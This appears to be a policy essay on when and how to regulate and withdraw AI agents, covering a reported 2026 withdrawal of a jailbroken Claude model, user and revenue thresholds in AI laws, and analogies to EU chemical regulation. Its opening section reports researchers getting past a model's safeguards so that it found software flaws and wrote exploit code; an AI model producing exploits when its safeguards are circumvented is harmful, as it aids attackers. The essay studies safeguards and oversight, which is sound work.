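In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew a leading model worldwide three days after launching it. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released Claude Fable 5 for general use on 9 June, with strong safeguards. It released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get past some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, after learning of the researchers' report, the US government imposed export controls on both models. The order barred only foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, as DW reported. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so the company suspended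 both models for everyone.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had first agreed to security commitments. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and sends the blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

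Users therefore lost the model for 19 days and got back a more restricted version. Until 7 July, subscribers could spend at most half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5, and after that they had to pay for it separately. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged harmless coding requests more often. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reports that BridgeMind, a group that runs benchmarks, saw the model's debugging score fall from 86.2 to 25.9 and attributed the drop to requests that went to Opus 4.8. Nobody has independently verified those scores.

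The disruption was modest for the withdrawal of a flagship model, mainly because hardly anyone had had time to depend on it, and users could return to the model they had been using the week before. The case is good evidence that a provider can withdraw a model quickly, but it is little guide to withdrawing one that companies rely on to run their accounts departments.

The suspension also shows what can happen without an agreed threshold. Anthropic says several less capable models could find the same flaws, and every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration. If so, the suspension gave little protection against this technique, though Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026), the company argued that releasing advanced models would become extremely difficult if every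 isolated jailbreak led to a withdrawal.

Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack takes, and how easily people can find the technique. A government could set a response for each level of severity and reserve suspension for the highest. The technique in the Amazon report would score low on added ability, by Anthropic's account.

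### Hosted and downloadable models

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 because it is a hosted model, which runs on computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners control. Customers send requests to it and never have a copy. A developer that publishes a model for download can later delete the file from its site, but not the copies other people have made. Kimi K2.7, one of the models that Anthropic says could reproduce the exploit, belongs to a Chinese family of downloadable models. An order like the one in June would have done little about copies already on users' computers.

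A regulator may still be able to control what a downloaded model does. Banks can hold payments to new payees for 24 hours, no matter which model sent them, and companies that rent out computing power can refuse to run a particular model. Neither measure helps much against someone who uses the model offline to plan an attack.

Suppose a hosted agent makes nine million unapproved payments a week, and agents built on a similar downloadable model make one million. Withdrawing the hosted agent would cut the total by 90% if its customers went back to having clerks make payments. If a third of its payments moved to the downloadable model, the total would fall by only 60%, to four million. That could still prevent many accidents, but it wouldn't affect a criminal who needs only one copy of the downloadable model.

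Users of a downloadable model can't lose access overnight because of a mistaken or overly broad order, and a hospital might reasonably prefer one for that reason. But this also makes a late trigger much less useful, because a justified order can't cut off access overnight either.

### What the critics say

*Social Control of Technological Risks* accepts that knowledge and control are in tension but argues that the dilemma is less disabling than it sounds. A new technology can have familiar risks. Regulators may already understand the pollutants in a new engine's exhaust, for example. Governments let millions of dirty cars onto the roads and cleaned them up afterwards, with considerable success. The article adds that this approach works only if the environment doesn't suddenly collapse or suffer irreversible damage in the meantime.

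The article even counts civilian nuclear power, which Collingridge considered the clearest case of his dilemma, as a success in managing risk. It attributes this success to multiple layers of protection and the small number of sites, run by competent organisations. A defender of Collingridge could reply that a safe reactor may still be an expensive mistake that takes decades to correct. Hosted models, like nuclear power, have few operators, so lessons and restrictions can spread quickly. But the article also lists diffuse, loosely defined capabilities among the hardest risks to manage. An agent with a browser and few limits fits this description better than one that only pays invoices, whose risks are fairly familiar.

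Leaded petrol was widely adopted despite an early warning. The European Environment Agency's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* recounts how the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that lead was as serious a threat to public health as infectious diseases. The United States still adopted leaded petrol as its main fuel in 1925, and Germany and Britain phased it out only decades later. Better early evidence would not have been enough without someone willing to act on it, which is a reason to decide on the response in advance.

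Croy objects to the remedy because flexibility costs money, and if nobody can predict a technology's harms, nobody can tell how much flexibility is worth paying for. Collingridge's answer was that people can judge how flexible a system is by looking at the system itself. That seems right for agents, since a separate switch for payments clearly makes payment mistakes easier to correct, but it doesn't settle how much to spend on the switch. Croy thinks foresight is a matter of degree, noting that people could forecast the effects of electric cars in 1990 much better than those of cars in 1908. He would include some easily corrected options in any set of alternatives without requiring every technology to be easy to correct.

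Genus and Stirling are more sympathetic to Collingridge. They think scholars often cite the dilemma but neglect the rest of his work, especially his concern with experts and powerful organisations that escape criticism. They also object that he doesn't explain how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, or how those people could gain influence over it. With payment agents, the people affected would include suppliers who get paid late and never chose to deal with an agent. Genus and Stirling add that his preference for small steps fits badly with problems that need rapid, large-scale change, such as climate change. They answer that many small steps can add up to a large change, but accept that some of the tension remains.

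They also discuss the criticism that Collingridge treats technology and society as separate things. Collingridge replied in 1985 that the story of technology obviously includes its social and institutional sides. Nordmann (2010), in *A forensics of wishing*, objects to searching for the right moment to shape the future, because nobody controls it. But he notes that Collingridge wanted ongoing control, and that societies can learn by trying something, observing the effects and adjusting. A trigger is compatible with this view if someone keeps measuring after it fires and changes the safeguard if it doesn't work.

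### Keeping agents easy to withdraw

Before a payment agent becomes popular, its provider could commit to a trigger for the 24-hour hold on payments to new payees. Customers who knew about the hold wouldn't promise their suppliers instant payment. The provider could also write the hold into its contracts so customers couldn't sue when it took effect. But customers have no reason to insist on a restriction they dislike, and a company can drop a voluntary promise, as Anthropic did with its conditions for halting development. A regulator would therefore need the power to enforce the commitment.

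The provider can also build in ways to switch off only part of the agent. In June 2026, Anthropic had no way to switch Fable 5 off for foreign nationals alone, so American users also lost access under an order that didn't cover them. A payment agent could have separate switches for new payees, large transfers and browser access, and a setting that lets it prepare payments without sending them. These switches would need strong protection, because whoever controlled them could stop thousands of companies' payments. Users could remove the switches from a downloaded model.

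Off switches help less if customers have nobody to take over the agent's work. A company with two clerks could keep two more in reserve for, say, $120,000 a year. If losing the agent would cost the company $1 million and the extra clerks would halve that loss, employing them saves money on average only if the chance of a sudden withdrawal is above 24% a year. Few managers would estimate it that high. But their calculation leaves out the harm to suppliers who would be paid late, so a regulator might have reason to require a reserve that few companies would choose for themselves.

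Temporary authorisation makes permission expire by default. For example, a regulator could let an agent make payments without approval for 12 months and renew the permission only if the provider showed that losses had stayed low. The regulator then wouldn't have to prove harm to end the permission. But if the agent went from 500 customers to 40,000 in that time, refusing to renew would be as disruptive as a ban, and the regulator would probably renew the permission anyway.

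The permission therefore needs a cap on the number of customers or payments, which the regulator could raise at each renewal. Staggered expiry dates would also help. If a twelfth of customers' permissions expired each month, companies would have up to a year to rehire, though the average agent would keep running for another six months. That delay is too long for a dangerous agent but reasonable for one that merely makes too many mistakes.

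Access limits at launch work in a similar way, because customers who never had a function haven't reorganised their work around it. DW reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, and OpenAI later limited access to Astra's most powerful cyber functions. The drawback is that the developer learns less about ordinary use, because a few expert partners make different mistakes from the public.

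### When a late trigger is good enough

A late trigger is acceptable if the harm so far is tolerable and mostly reversible, someone is measuring it, and a safeguard can still be applied to the agents causing it. Misdirected payments meet these conditions when banks keep good records and can recover most of the money.

A safeguard is also easier to impose late if it changes how people use the agent without taking it away. Suppose 5% of the company's 16,000 monthly invoices come from new payees, and a clerk needs four minutes to check each one before payment. The checks would take about 53 hours a month, which the two remaining clerks can manage. The regulator could require these checks years after the agent became popular, while a complete ban would leave the company with thousands of unpaid bills.

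A late trigger remains a bad choice for catastrophes that a single user or escaped agent could cause. It can also be a bad choice for slow harms. Henderson expected lead poisoning to develop so gradually that people would hardly notice it, and by the time a government acted, many people would already have been exposed for years. If agents gradually erode the skills people need to supervise them, complaints and payment records may look normal throughout, so a regulator would have to test those skills directly while enough experienced staff remain to teach them.

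## User counts and revenue thresholds in AI law

Several laws already impose duties on AI companies whose user counts or revenue exceed a threshold. Both numbers can roughly measure exposure, but legislators also use them to exempt small companies from rules they couldn't afford to follow. A threshold that exempts small companies may measure exposure badly, because even a small company's agent can handle money for many people.

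### The EU AI Act's 10,000 business users

The AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must evaluate the model, assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes that models above the training-compute threshold have systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate others. Annex XIII lists the criteria the Commission must consider, two of which concern use. One is whether the model has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach, which the Act presumes once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The other is the number of registered end-users, for which the Act gives no figure.

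Having 10,000 business users doesn't trigger any duty by itself. It satisfies one criterion, which the Commission weighs alongside others such as the model's size and benchmark results. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks when a model meets the Act's capability condition, which the Act presumes from training compute. Reaching 10,000 business users carries no such deadline, and developers don't have to report the number routinely. The criterion counts businesses that have access, so a company that signed up and never sent a request counts as much as one whose agents make a million payments.

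Agents also fit awkwardly into the rest of the Act. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act tacitly assumes AI systems with clear boundaries, fairly stable risks and a clear division of responsibility among people. The Act's strictest duties for AI systems, which now start in December 2027 or August 2028, depend mainly on what a system is used for, such as education or the administration of justice. An agent that pays invoices would probably not be subject to them, regardless of how many customers it had.

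### A proposal for counting a model's users

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure reach under the Act. The study was written for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, but doesn't represent the Commission's position.

They use the earlier definition of reach, which covers only people who interact directly with a model. This includes people who type a question, upload a document or send requests from a program, but not those who read an AI-written article or have their email sorted by an AI spam filter. If such indirect exposure counted, nearly every internet user would be within reach of every major model, and the number would be useless to a regulator.

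Each month, every company that gives people access to a model, whether or not it built the model, would report how many users sent it more than *N* requests. Where users don't have to register, the company would count IP addresses, which is less accurate because one person can use several. The regulator would add up the counts for each model. Röttger and colleagues reject surveys because few people know which version of a model they are using. They reject public proxies such as downloads for much the same reasons given earlier.

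People who use a model through an API are harder to count, because one account may belong to a company whose app serves thousands of people. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that counting accounts could substantially understate reach, so they propose that the company running the app report its own users. If a travel company builds a chatbot on Claude and 300,000 people use it, Anthropic would report one API user and the travel company would report 300,000. The total would be too high by one, a negligible error.

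Counting users works for chatbots, but an agent that pays suppliers may have no users except the few employees who set it up. Röttger and colleagues also prefer counting users to counting API requests, because a single user can make many requests. For agents, that is a good reason to count requests as well, since an account that sends 50 requests a month and one whose agents send 50 million would each add one user to the total.

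The proposal has two thresholds to set. A company would have to start reporting at perhaps a few thousand users, a level that Röttger and colleagues expect to cover hundreds of companies. A model's reach would count towards systemic risk only at a much higher number, probably in the millions. *N* should be above one, to exclude people who try a model once, but low enough to include casual users. Because nobody knows how many people in the EU use each model, reporting would begin several months before the regulator set the thresholds. A company would then keep reporting until it could show that it was below the reporting threshold.

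Developers could stay below the higher threshold without trying, because users are counted separately for each version of a model. If the threshold is five million and a developer's eight million users are split evenly between two versions, neither version reaches it.

Röttger and colleagues claim that risks from reach are probably less severe than risks from advanced capabilities but are "almost certainly materialising right now". They mean models that subtly bias what people read, for example by arguing against AI regulation, reinforcing gender stereotypes or favouring American cultural norms. If such a model, which need not be especially capable, changes the mind of one user in 500 (an invented figure), it affects ten people out of 5,000 users and 100,000 out of 50 million. Röttger and colleagues give examples of these biases but don't measure changes in opinion, so their confidence rests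 on how widely people use the models and how plausible small effects are.

According to the study, reach alone doesn't plausibly cause catastrophes. That is reasonable for a chatbot that shapes opinions, but less so for agents that manage savings, because wide use of similar agents could contribute to a bank run. The study doesn't cover the use of models in critical settings such as finance and health care.

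It is also unclear whether reach alone could justify systemic-risk status. Röttger and colleagues think the Act lets the Commission take reach into account, and one of the Act's recitals supports this view by referring to high-impact capabilities "or" significant market impact due to reach. But the Act defines systemic risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models, so a widely used model without such capabilities seems to fit the recital better than the definition.

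Designation might not help much either. Röttger and colleagues checked a draft of the EU's Code of Practice and found that developers could apply most of its duties to bias, but that the four risks it singled out all came from advanced capabilities. They add that a reach-based criterion would burden more companies, could be politically contentious, and would require regulators with expertise in social effects as well as model safety.

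### ChatGPT and the 45 million threshold

The EU's Digital Services Act already attaches fixed consequences to a user threshold, which applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Under Article 33, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the Commission adjusts the threshold when the EU's population changes by at least 5%. Companies calculate and publish their own user counts, and the Commission designates the services that qualify.

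On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. It must assess and reduce risks, including those to minors, users' mental well-being, elections and public security. The Act also requires independent audits and gives approved researchers access to data. Auditors can see all relevant data, including data on algorithms (Council of the EU, 2022).

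OpenAI's reported number of monthly EU users passed the 45 million threshold long before these duties applied. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* gives an average of 41.3 million for the six months to March 2025, up from 11.2 million reported in October 2024. By October 2025 OpenAI was reporting 120.4 million, according to Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms*, and the designation came ten months later. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives the latest figure, 185.6 million for the six months to September 2026, which is over four times the threshold.

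Part of the delay probably came from deciding what kind of service ChatGPT is. Agence Europe noted in 2025 that it wasn't strictly a search service, so its inclusion was still hypothetical. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* reports that the Commission eventually called it a "hybrid service" because it answers prompts and can also search the web. A user threshold can therefore give little lead time if the law doesn't clearly cover the product, even when nobody disputes the user count.

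The published figure includes only people who use ChatGPT's search function. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) call these users "only a slice" of ChatGPT's EU user base. They think the ordinary chat function might count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess, but how far the duties extend will depend on how the Commission supervises the company.

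Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A “Very Large Online Search Engine” In The EU* explains that the Commission can end a service's designation under the Digital Services Act after a full year below 45 million users, so a brief drop in users doesn't end the company's duties. The threshold measures reach fairly well for a service that gives people information. It is a poor measure for agents because companies may leave bots and other automated users out of the count where they can do so without extra tracking, according to Prighter's *Recital 77*. Yet under the same Act, companies should consider the risks from bots and other automated behaviour on their services.

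### The $500 million revenue line

California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The law calls a developer a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Large developers must publish a safety framework and send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state. Smaller frontier developers must still report critical safety incidents and publish basic information about new models. Each company decides for itself whether it qualifies, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

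Illinois's SB 315 uses the same $500 million revenue threshold. New York's legislature originally set the RAISE Act's threshold at $100 million in total computing costs for training. The final version, which takes effect in January 2027, uses California's revenue threshold instead and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents.

These laws use training compute to identify models that might be dangerous, then use revenue to exempt smaller companies from the heavier duties. Neither measures how people use agents. The revenue threshold counts all of a company's revenue, so Google would still exceed it if nobody used its AI. A laboratory that spent $2 billion on research but had no customers would be exempt from the heavier duties, no matter how capable its internal agents were.

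The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz argues for revenue thresholds in *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, a conversation between Guido Appenzeller, an investing partner, and Matt Perault, its head of AI policy. Appenzeller calls any compute threshold a "time bomb" because chips keep getting faster. He also asks whose computation counts when a start-up builds on a model another company trained. Revenue shows that a product has reached the market, and a company with high revenue can probably afford lawyers. Appenzeller says that writing an impact report would substantially slow down a seven-person start-up, which might have to hire someone or bring in an outside firm.

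The firm invests in such start-ups and gains if the rules don't apply to them. That doesn't make the argument wrong, and the rules do impose costs on small companies. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, which defends training-compute thresholds as a filter for closer scrutiny, also lists sparing small companies and researchers as an advantage of these thresholds. But a revenue threshold solves only part of Appenzeller's problem in California, because a company still has to work out whether its model exceeds the compute threshold.

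The firm also complains that one company reached $500 million in annualised revenue after about 15 months, which would put it in the same category as Google. This overstates how soon the law would apply, because annualised revenue is the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12. If the company's monthly revenue rose steadily from zero, it would have earned only about $310 million in those 15 months. The law would also apply only if the company had trained a frontier model.

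Revenue is a poor measure of exposure mainly because prices vary. A provider that charges 20 cents per payment earns $500 million from 2.5 billion payments a year. If the price falls to two cents, the same revenue represents 25 billion payments. A company that lets people download its model for free may earn nothing even if millions of agents run on it.

### User thresholds in China and South Korea

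In December 2025, China's internet regulator drafted a much more direct user trigger in its rules for AI services that imitate human personality and emotional interaction. Under the draft, a provider had to carry out a safety assessment and submit it to the provincial regulator once it had one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. It also had to do so when it launched the service or made major technical changes, regardless of its user numbers. The final rules took effect in July 2026.

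The Chinese draft comes closest of these rules to a deployment trigger because it ties a specific safety measure to a number of users. But it concerns services such as AI companions, where the person at risk is usually the user. It would not cover an agent that pays invoices without imitating a person.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, uses user and revenue thresholds for a narrower purpose, which is to decide when a foreign AI company without an office in the country must appoint a local representative to deal with the regulator. A company must do so if, for example, it had total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $700 million) in the previous year, earned at least 10 billion won (about $7 million) from AI services, or averaged at least a million Korean users a day over the last three months of the year. The Act's main safety duties for advanced AI depend on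 training compute instead, so reaching a million daily users doesn't by itself require a company to adopt stronger safeguards.

### Regulating companies instead of models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that rules for the most advanced AI should cover the companies that build it, rather than particular models or uses. Its sample rule would apply to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one.

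They argue that many risks aren't tied to any one model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its security, or combine several small models into a dangerous system. A training compute threshold would miss the third case if each model stayed below it. Training compute is already a poor measure of capability, because small reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1-mini performed very well in mathematics and coding.

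A rule that covers companies also removes the need to decide when an updated model counts as new. A developer could report major new capabilities at regular intervals and whenever it makes a decision likely to add significant capability, whatever it calls the product. This would help with the bookkeeping agent that switches to a stronger model overnight, provided that the report came before the switch. A company covered because of its spending also can't escape the law by choosing not to look for dangerous abilities, as it might if the law applied only after it found one.

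Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight, so regulators supervise the whole bank. The comparison fits hosted agents better than downloadable models, because the developer of a hosted agent can change the model or its safeguards at any time.

A company could try to avoid the rule by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that any such attempt would be obvious. Another objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to cheaper models built by companies below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan think regulating the leading companies would still be necessary then, but admit they have no very good answer for the companies below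 it.

The proposal benefits start-ups, which the rule wouldn't cover, and businesses that use AI, which would have fewer rules to follow. But its supporters have less obvious commercial interests than an investment firm. Ramakrishnan is a law professor at Yale, and Ball co-wrote the paper before joining the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Their spending trigger would cover a laboratory with no revenue, which California's heavier duties don't. However, it identifies companies capable of building advanced AI and doesn't measure exposure, so a regulator would need the resulting reports to learn what agents do.

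### One customer with 10,000 agents

Suppose a payroll company runs 10,000 agents on another company's model. Each agent pays the weekly wages of 100 people, so together they pay a million people. The wages average $800, so the agents pay out $800 million a week. Twelve employees supervise them. The people who receive the wages have never used the model, and most don't know it exists.

If one payment in 10,000 goes to the wrong account, 100 people miss their wages each week. If a model update makes every agent misread bank details on the same day, a million people miss their wages. The payroll company pays the developer $200 a month per agent, or $24 million a year. The table shows how much this customer would add to the figures each rule uses.

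| Rule | What the payroll company adds |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex XIII | One business user out of 10,000, and at most 12 end-users |
| Röttger and colleagues' proposal | One API user, plus 12 people who use the payroll company's own interface, though the company is too small to have to report them |
| Digital Services Act | Nothing, because a payroll service is neither an online platform nor a search engine |
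| California, Illinois and New York | $24 million in revenue for the developer, or 4.8% of the $500 million line |
| China's draft for humanlike services | Nothing, because the agents don't imitate a person |
| South Korea | At most 12 users a day out of a million, though $24 million is over three times the AI revenue line |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample rule | Nothing, because a new customer doesn't change research spending |

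The result would hardly change if the payroll company's agents also used ChatGPT search to look up tax rules. Under the Digital Services Act, any person or company that uses a service counts as a recipient, as DSA Observatory's *Average monthly active recipients in the DSA* explains. The payroll company would therefore add one recipient, or none if OpenAI excluded automated users.

South Korea's revenue threshold is the only one this customer alone would push a developer over, and the main consequence would be having to appoint a local representative. Most leading developers already have revenue well above $500 million, so winning or losing this customer wouldn't change their duties in California. The payroll company wouldn't become a frontier developer under any of the American laws, however much it grew, because it doesn't train models. But it can do the most to prevent missed wages, for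 example by having its staff approve every change of bank details.

Under Röttger and colleagues' proposal, a harmless recipe app with 50 million European users would exceed a threshold of a few million.

### Counting the people affected

A better measure for the payroll company would be the number of people whose money, legal rights, employment or personal records its agents changed in a month. The company can get this number, one million, from its payroll list, but the developer sees only API requests and may not be able to tell how many people they concern.

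This unit leaves out people who only read something an AI wrote, so it avoids Röttger and colleagues' objection that indirect exposure includes almost everyone. The line would sometimes be hard to draw, because a spam filter changes very little when it hides an advertisement but can matter a lot when it hides a job offer. EU data protection law already has a similar test for automated decisions, based on whether they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The Digital Services Act also counts more than direct interaction. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* defines active recipients to include people who only see information on a platform.

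Counting people would leave out repeated actions, so the company should also report how many payments its agents send without human approval. Paying weekly wages to a million people takes about 4.3 million payments in an average month. If staff approve 5% of them, the agents send about 4.1 million without approval. The company should also report the most its agents could transfer in a day under their current permissions. That might be $5 billion, even though they normally pay $800 million a week.

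Under hypothetical thresholds of 100,000 affected people or one million unapproved payments a month, the payroll company would meet both and the recipe app would meet neither. The payroll company could get below the first threshold by splitting itself into 20 subsidiaries that each affect 50,000 people, so the law should count companies under common control together, as Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest for research spending.

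A regulator would have to combine reports from many companies to find out how much depends on one model. It could add up payments without double counting, but adding up people would count someone three times if different agents handled their wages, rent and insurance. Removing the duplicates would require a list of names, which would create a privacy problem. The regulator could use the number of people to judge each company and the number of payments to judge dependence on a model.

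The main drawback is that businesses that use AI would have to do the counting. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a Texas bill, HB 1709, might have required a small business to write a risk assessment to advertise a job on social media. Reporting three numbers would be much less work, and a bakery whose agent pays 15 employees would be far below any sensible threshold. A three-person start-up that pays 200,000 people's wages would have to report, and its small staff is no reason to exempt it.

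Revenue could still determine how much a company has to spend on complying. Under the Digital Services Act, the number of users decides whether the heavier duties apply, but the measures a company takes should be proportionate to its economic capacity. Similarly, a start-up could file a short monthly report while a payroll company with $2 billion in revenue paid for a yearly audit, but both would need to check changes to bank details.

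## Hazard and exposure in chemical regulation

User counts and revenue are weak measures of what an agent can do, just as the quantity of a chemical on the market is not a measure of its toxicity. Chemical regulators distinguish hazard, a substance's inherent ability to cause harm, from exposure, the amount that reaches people or the environment. Concentrated acid in a sealed tank, for example, is a serious hazard, but there is almost no exposure to it.

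The EU's main chemicals law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), known as REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), combines hazard and exposure. It makes companies responsible for ensuring that their substances don't harm people or the environment. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) handles their registrations.

### Duties at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes

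Under EU law, a company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year generally has to register it before selling it. The larger the quantity, the more the company must find out about the substance's hazards (EUR-Lex, 2015).

| Quantity per company per year | What the company must supply |
|---|---|
| 1 tonne or more | Basic data, such as flammability and short-term toxicity to small water animals |
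| 10 tonnes or more | More toxicity data and a chemical safety assessment |
| 100 tonnes or more | Also proposals for longer tests, such as 90-day animal studies |
| 1,000 tonnes or more | Also proposals for the most demanding tests, such as further studies of effects on reproduction |

As soon as a company reaches the next tonnage band, it must tell ECHA what further information it needs. From 100 tonnes, it proposes the longer tests to ECHA before running them, partly so that ECHA can prevent needless animal tests. The company may therefore sell more than 100 tonnes before anyone has the results.

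In the chemical safety assessment, the company first examines whether the substance could harm health, catch fire or explode, damage the environment, or persist and build up in living things. The quantity of the substance determines how closely the company studies these hazards. The company has to estimate exposure only if the substance meets certain hazard criteria. Under a similar rule for agents, a recipe agent with 50 million users would need a thorough capability evaluation because of its popularity, but nobody would have to count its actions if the evaluation found nothing dangerous.

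Companies that register the same substance normally submit their hazard data jointly, but each reports its own uses. Companies that build agents on the same model could likewise share the developer's capability tests and report their own agents' permissions and actions. They would still have to test any tools and instructions they added.

### What tonnage misses

Suppose one company makes 1,000 tonnes of a chemical in closed equipment, and 0.001% of it, or 10 kilograms, escapes. Another puts five tonnes of a fragrance into household sprays, and 90% of it, or 4,500 kilograms, ends up in the air of people's homes. The fragrance reaches people in far larger amounts, but five tonnes is below the ten-tonne threshold for a safety assessment.

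REACH corrects for this in several places, which suggests its drafters didn't trust tonnage alone to predict exposure. Companies in the lowest tonnage band must supply some information about exposure, and those in higher bands can skip certain tests if they show that exposure is low enough. Companies have lighter duties for some contained substances, and regulators can prioritize widely dispersed ones for the strictest controls. These corrections are only indirect evidence that tonnage mispredicts exposure, and they don't show how large the errors would be without them.

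The thresholds also apply to each company separately. If 200 importers each bring in nine tonnes of the same substance, 1,800 tonnes enter the EU and none of the importers has to do a safety assessment.

Regulators have long had doubts about the lowest band. RPA's *REACH Article 138 1-10 tonnes reviews* explains that REACH requires the European Commission to review its requirements for substances between one and ten tonnes. AgencyIQ's *REACH revision status report* (2023) describes Commission plans to demand more data on low-tonnage chemicals as part of a wider reform. But in April 2026 the Commission abandoned its plan to revise the law. According to National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026), it could still demand more data by amending the annexes, which doesn't involve the European Parliament. A law on AI agents could also put its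 thresholds in an annex, since they will probably need to change more often than the duties they trigger.

Enforcement is a bigger weakness. The Council of the European Union's *REACH Regulation* (2026), a background paper for ministers, describes a targeted project in which inspectors carried out 2,603 checks in 29 countries. One in three substances in imported mixtures lacked the required registration. Targeted checks may find more violations than random ones would, but the result suggests that any trigger could be unreliable if it depends on companies to count and declare their own quantities. According to the paper, parcels sent directly to online shoppers also make inspections harder. A regulator would have similar trouble with agents that people download from abroad.

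### The risk characterisation ratio

For a hazardous substance, the company compares the estimated exposure with a level it considers safe:

risk characterisation ratio = estimated exposure ÷ level judged safe

Suppose rats show no ill effects from breathing a solvent at 200 milligrams per cubic metre. Toxicologists might divide this by 100, to allow for differences between rats and people and between one person and another, and get a safe level of 2 milligrams. If workers who fill cans with the solvent breathe air containing 6 milligrams per cubic metre, the ratio of their exposure to the safe level is 3. An extractor fan that removes 90% of the vapour lowers the concentration to 0.6 milligrams and the ratio to 0.3.

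A ratio below 1 counts as safe. *Industrial Chemicals*, a guide by the consultancy EBRC, explains that when the first result is above 1, the company can usually lower the exposure estimate by using a more realistic model. This is reasonable because the simple models are designed to overestimate exposure. But a company that wants to sell the solvent has a reason to keep refining its estimate if the ratio is 1.2, and no reason to recheck it if the ratio is 0.8.

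According to ECHA's *Guidance on Information Requirements and Chemical Safety Assessment* (2016), a company repeats its assessment of a chemical's use until it either shows that it can control the risk or decides to advise against the use. If it advises against the use, it must inform ECHA and its customers.

EcoShape's *PEC PNEC approach* (2020) describes a rough scale for judging environmental risks by the size of the ratio. A ratio between 1 and 10 is of lower concern, one between 10 and 100 means more data are needed, and one above 100 means action is needed to reduce the risk.

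*Risk characterisation*, a guide from the French national research organisation CNRS, makes clear that the calculation assumes the company's safeguards are in place. If the fan breaks and nobody notices, the workers breathe three times the safe level while the safety report still lists a ratio of 0.3.

### Substances of very high concern

REACH also lets authorities act on hazard alone, without showing that many people are exposed. They can list a substance as being of very high concern if, for example, it causes cancer, damages fertility, or persists in the environment and builds up in living things. Suppliers must then tell business customers if a product contains more than 0.1% of the substance by weight, and must tell consumers who ask.

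Some of these substances later become subject to authorisation, which means that after a set date a company can use them only with permission or under an exemption. Priority normally goes to substances that meet one or more of three criteria: they persist and build up, they have "wide dispersive use" (many people or places release them), or companies sell them in high volumes. The number given priority also depends on how many applications ECHA and the Commission can handle.

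Hazard therefore determines whether a substance goes on the list, while volume and use help determine when it needs authorisation. Listing by hazard suits dangerous abilities in agents well. Regulators could require a developer to report that its agent can launder money, and to take precautions, before the agent has any customers. Setting the timing by volume and use would be a mistake for abilities that could let one user cause a catastrophe, because the authorities might leave a little-used agent until last.

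### Chemicals that stay contained

An intermediate is a substance that a company makes only to turn it into another substance. If it never leaves the reaction equipment, REACH doesn't apply to it. If the company isolates it, for instance by storing it in a tank before the next step, the company must register it from one tonne a year. The company can submit much less data than a full registration requires, but only if it confirms that it rigorously contains the substance by technical means throughout the substance's life. Isolated intermediates don't need authorisation, even if they are substances of very high concern.

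REACH has a separate exemption for research and development. A company that notifies ECHA of a substance it is developing does not have to register it for five years, provided the quantity is limited to the amount necessary for the research. ECHA can require that only the staff of named customers handle the substance, under reasonably controlled conditions, and that it never reaches the public. ECHA can extend the exemption if the research justifies it.

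A developer could get similar treatment for a research model that it doesn't sell. The developer would name the teams and outside partners with access, keep the model isolated, and skip most of the reporting on use. The exemption would expire after a set period, such as a year, because models change faster than chemicals.

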